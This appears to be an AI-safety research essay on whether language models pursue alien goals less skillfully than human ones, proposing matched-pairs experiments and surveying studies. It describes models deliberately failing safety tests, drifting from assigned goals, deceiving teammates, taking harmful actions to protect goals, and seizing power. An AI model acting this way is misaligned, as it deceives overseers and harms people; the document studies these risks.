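| Knows but fails to act on it | Still poor | Still poor | Right |
| Dislikes the goal | Better | Perhaps better | Usually right |
| Suspects a test | Little change | Different | Usually right |

A model that was hiding its ability could also give wrong answers to the question. Arghal and colleagues mention that a system might deliberately fail a safety test when failing served its purposes. A short round of training on the factory's score might help reveal a hidden ability, since training tends to bring out an existing skill faster than it builds a new one. A sudden improvement would suggest that the model already had the skill, though it wouldn't show why the model hadn't used it.

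### What researchers have measured so far

None of these studies applied a measure of goal-directedness to an unprecedented goal. MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG only for simple programs in a small grid world, not for language models. Everitt and colleagues used tasks involving block towers, Arghal and colleagues used the task of walking to a marked square, and the drift experiments used goals concerning profits, emissions and hospital queues. Sobotka and colleagues' models played for points or to win.

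Molinaro and colleagues came closest, with a version of their game that replaced the potions and ingredients with invented words such as "dax" and "blicket". The differences between models and people remained. But the player still had to find the right ingredients for a chosen product, which is a familiar kind of task. The study measured which goals the models chose and how well they learned the recipes, not how much of their ability they used.

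## Whether a skill gap between human and alien goals would make AI safer

If language models pursue strange goals badly, that might make AI safer. A model that acquired a goal no person has would be bad at achieving it, and people could stop it before it did much damage. Whether anyone should rely on this depends on how large the skill gap is, what causes it and how long it lasts.

### Defining the gap

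Suppose the same model pursues a human-typical goal *H* and an alien goal *A*, meaning an unprecedented goal that people don't hold. Dollars and paperclips are different units, so each result first needs to go on a common scale:

$$S(g)=\frac{V_{\text{model}}(g)-V_{\text{random}}(g)}{V_{\text{best}}(g)-V_{\text{random}}(g)}$$

*V* is the average result by the goal's own measure, for the model, for random actions and for the best possible policy. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect play. The skill gap is then

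$$\Delta=S(H)-S(A)$$

Unlike Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, this counts a missing skill as part of the gap.

The best policy must also be equally hard to find for both goals. Suppose each switch on a panel of 20 lights its own lamp, while a second panel lights all 20 lamps for one combination of switches and none for any other. The best score is 20 on both, but a player can solve the first by flipping each switch once and may have to try about a million combinations to solve the second. An experimenter could check for such differences with a program that learns from scores and was not trained on text, as Tang and colleagues did with DreamerV3 in their altered survival game.

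No known study measures this gap directly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) has the closest design. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations as competition entries, and pairs of prompts differed only in what a sponsor would fund if the entry won. The researchers knew which outcomes each model preferred because they had already asked it to choose between many of them, such as saving people of different nationalities. Judges who couldn't see the prompts picked the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have written better, since entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the model to make a strong effort.

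The models worked about equally hard for causes they ranked high and low. This is only slight evidence against a skill gap between human and alien goals, because the task was always to win a writing contest and people care about all the causes. For designing a better test, it matters more that a model's reluctance can look like a lack of skill. When winning would fund something harmful, the entries beat those with no funded cause only 40.5% of the time, even after the researchers had removed refusals.

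### A matched-pairs experiment

A better test would vary the aim and the means separately. Imagine a simulated town where an agent either earns money or tries to have as many doors as possible facing north. In one version it trades ordinary goods, and a builder turns one door to face north for each dollar of profit. In the other, it operates an invented machine with unlabelled controls that produces either dollars or north-facing doors. The same actions are best whichever aim the agent has, so only the two kinds of means need a check for equal difficulty. Some invented scores show what the experiment could reveal:

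| Aim | Ordinary trading | Invented machine |
|---|---|---|
| Earn money | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Turn doors north | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The skill gap between making money by trading and getting north-facing doors with the machine is 0.40. Changing only the goal, with ordinary trading as the means, lowers skill by 0.05. Changing only the means lowers it by 0.30, and the remaining 0.05 comes from combining the two changes. An AI that wanted north-facing doors and could choose its own means would presumably trade, so the gap that matters for safety would be the 0.05 from changing the goal.

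The experimenter would need many such pairs, because one odd goal might have peculiar associations. The goals should be harmless and the tasks hard enough that models sometimes fail. Detecting small gaps also takes many runs. If each run either succeeds or fails and about half succeed, reliably detecting a gap of 20 percentage points takes around 100 runs per goal, but detecting a gap of 5 points takes around 1,600.

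Researchers should then give the same private tests to several generations of models, before and after further training. They could train one copy of each model on the money version, one on the doors and one on many unrelated goals. If only training on doors closed the gap, the missing skill would be specific to doors. If training on unrelated goals also closed it, developers might remove the gap unintentionally.

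In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained an open model to make investment choices with a chosen degree of risk aversion. They tried two target levels and recovered both with high precision from the model's decisions on choices it had not seen in training. That the new preference carried over is a hint about the copy that trains on an unusual aim, though picking from a menu takes far less skill than running a business.

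Finally, people who don't know the agent's aim should try to work it out from its logs, because a clumsy agent isn't necessarily easy to notice.

### The case for comfort

A skill gap could make AI safer in two ways. If skill comes from text about people pursuing their goals, a system with alien goals should be clumsy and therefore easy to catch. A capable system should also have motives that people recognise, which gives its overseers some idea of what to look for. Published arguments mostly support the claim about capable systems.

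In an essay for an AI risk contest, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are safer than agents trained only by reinforcement learning. A developer writes a language agent's goal in English, and the agent stores its beliefs and plans in English too. If the agent plans to seize power, people or even a weaker AI can read the plan and switch the agent off.

To illustrate how much this could matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Carlsmith's estimates for the steps to a catastrophe. He assigned a probability of 0.4 to safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones, 0.65 to some systems then seeking power, 0.4 to this power-seeking growing until humanity permanently lost control, and 0.95 to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut the first and third by a factor of ten and halve the second,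 which leaves about 0.05%. With milder cuts, the result is 1.9%. These two results differ by a factor of nearly 40, so the estimate depends mainly on how much one expects readable plans to reduce the risk.

Their argument doesn't depend on AI being clumsy at alien goals, and it even counts against that half of the hopeful case. They expect a language agent to use common sense to pursue whatever goal its developer writes down, even in unfamiliar situations. Such an agent would probably be good at an alien goal like turning doors north. They also predict that an agent which knows keys are only for opening chests won't collect spare ones. But the model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes picked up useless keys, so an agent can fail to separate means from ends even in a simple case.

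Part of the essay's answer to the fear that a model might secretly promote its own goals is also out of date. That part relies on nobody telling the model that it is driving an agent, but developers now routinely tell models this.

In its work on the persona selection model, Anthropic predicts that dangerous behaviour will come from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than from unpredictable alien drives. It expects this to help with detection, because if a model represents its own deception much as it represents a deceptive person in a novel, researchers can use the many deceivers in its training text to learn what to look for inside it. In a shorter announcement, *Persona selection model*, Anthropic adds that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

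Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He objects to the assumption that AI models must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He thinks models inherit a wide range of human-like motives from pre-training, and that post-training mostly selects among these instead of giving the model a new goal.

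However, a model can talk like a person without choosing goals as people do. In the potion game, Molinaro and colleagues found that most models tended to pick the first goal on offer, while people did not. This tendency is trivial, but nobody would have predicted it from how characters in novels behave.

### Why a gap may protect people very little

Many of the worst goals are entirely human. People have written at length about how to gain power, take revenge and get rich by fraud, so a model with those aims would have plenty of skilled examples to learn from. Amodei accepts this, and suggests that a model might seek power because it has picked up the personality of an evil mastermind, not because it has worked out that power is useful. Recognising the motive would help investigators, but it wouldn't always keep them from being deceived, since people who recognise greed still fall for swindlers.

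In *Even More Deception* (2026), researchers gave single players in a hidden-role game objectives that conflicted with their team's. The team won about 71% of games when everyone followed their original objective. A malevolent player in the role of the Seer, who has extra information, cut the win rate by up to 57%. This is only weak evidence of skill at being malevolent, because a player can also ruin a team by playing badly. For each of the four models, the team did worst when its Doctor pursued an individualist objective.

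A model may also be more willing to do harm for an important human cause than for a pointless alien one. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, asked one open model, Qwen2.5-32B, to rank goals by how bad it would be to lose them and harms by severity. They then made it choose between doing harm to protect a goal and giving the goal up. The sum of the two rankings explained over half of the variation in its choices for new combinations, and the model leaned more towards harm when the goal was more important. An alien goal such as north-facing doors would presumably rank near the bottom.

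Pursuing an alien goal often takes only ordinary means. Someone who wants prime-length strings or north-facing doors needs money first, and experiments on instrumental strategies suggest that models can tell when a shortcut serves their task. An agent with such a goal would look like any other business while it was earning money. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong objective may appear competent and even helpful, because good behaviour is useful to it. Its lack of skill at the alien goal might show only at the end, when it tried to use its resources to get what it wanted.

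Reinforcement learning could close the gap for any goal that developers score, as RLVR has done for some invented puzzles. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that language agents may struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, and that this would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. Anthropic notes that programs have learned to play Go and chess at superhuman levels without human examples. It expects that training language models at a much larger scale could produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't belong to any human-like character.

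Developers are unlikely to score an AI on north-facing doors, but a goal that a model acquires by accident will probably be close to something they did score, so the model may have had a lot of practice at it. Anthropic gives the example of a system trained to keep users engaged, which might learn to switch to whichever character holds a particular user's attention. The system as a whole would be good at maximising engagement, but none of the characters would have that goal, so a search for a manipulative character would find nothing.

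Even a real gap might close with the next model, as the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 suggests. A constant gap wouldn't protect anyone for long, because safety depends on a model's absolute skill at the alien goal. Suppose the length of job that models can finish doubles every six months, and today's model can finish jobs four times as long when pursuing money as when pursuing doors. The model released a year from now would then be as good at pursuing doors as today's is at pursuing money.

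Jaipersaud and Creager show that a model can appear well behaved because it fails to finish a task. They split the rate of harmful actions into two factors: how often a model reaches a decision when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm, and how often it then chooses harm. When the model had to act through a simulated mailbox and similar environments, its harmful-action rate was low mostly because it never reached a decision, not because it refused. If a model reaches a decision in 10% of runs and chooses harm in half of those, it does harm in 5% of runs. If a more capable successor has the same preferences but reaches a decision in 80% of runs, it does harm in 40%.

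### What Yudkowsky and Soares hold

Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect a lasting gap. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, they write that in principle it is almost never much harder to pursue a goal, such as making titanium cubes, for its own sake than as a means to something else.

They also argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, makes it especially easy to instil complicated, weird and unintended goals. They therefore think an AI is likely to end up with alien goals and would pursue them competently. Human-like answers don't reassure them much, because a superintelligence that wanted cubes could get top marks in an ethics exam by calculating what people consider right, without acting on it.

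Yudkowsky also rejects Amodei's complaint about single-minded machines. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a LessWrong post about Amodei's essay, quotes his reply that writers use an AI with one goal only because it is easier to explain. An AI that wanted paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would give the same result. Suppose it has *R* units of metal and values a division of them at

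$$U=1000\sqrt{x}+(R-x)$$

where *x* is the metal it uses for paperclips and the rest becomes staples. Each further paperclip adds less than the one before, and beyond 250,000 units the AI does better to make staples. With a billion units of metal, it would use 99.975% for staples. It has two goals, but to an observer it looks obsessed with one.

The example assumes an agent that calculates the value of every outcome and picks the best, and Amodei doubts that models work like this. The main dispute is therefore whether further training turns a collection of human-like habits into such an agent, rather than how many goals it has. The post's author expects that it will, because he sees psychological complexity as a way of coping with limitations that more advanced systems won't have. Anthropic reports no sign of this during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training and the persona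 model seemed to predict behaviour as well as before. That report is the company's informal impression, not a measurement, and it covers one year.

### When the strange goal is the safe one

A skill gap could also make AI more dangerous, because people want models to pursue some unusual goals too. Most writing about success describes getting more of something, but an operator might want an agent to keep a reservoir between two levels, or to stop once it has done enough. In Pihlakas and Kuriakose's balance-keeping tasks, older models sometimes started well and then pushed one quantity up without limit. A model with no goal of its own could similarly flood a valley if it fell back on the familiar aim of storing more water.

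The lapse might be hard to spot in what the agent writes. In the simulated investment fund, Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* found that models which drifted after a temporary change of goal almost always described their goal as a mixture of the original and temporary ones. An agent that reported "balancing flood safety with water supply" would sound sensible, even if its instructions had mentioned only flood safety. But the goals the models stated generally matched what they did, so someone could detect the drift by asking an agent what it is trying to achieve and comparing the answer closely with the original instructions.

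Several traits that would make an AI easier to control are also rare in human text, including fiction. Anthropic lists being comfortable with being switched off, coping without lasting memory and coordinating with many copies of oneself. Its remedy is to write new stories about AIs that behave well and include them in training. It cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which models behaved better when their pre-training text included more descriptions of well-behaved AIs.

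The matched pairs could test this risk. An agent would have to raise the reservoir's water level as high as possible in one version and keep it within a narrow band in the other. Running the text-free program on both versions would check that neither was harder. A large gap would give a developer reason to train the model on limits and stopping points before giving it control of a real reservoir, and that training might also make it better at other goals people seldom write about.
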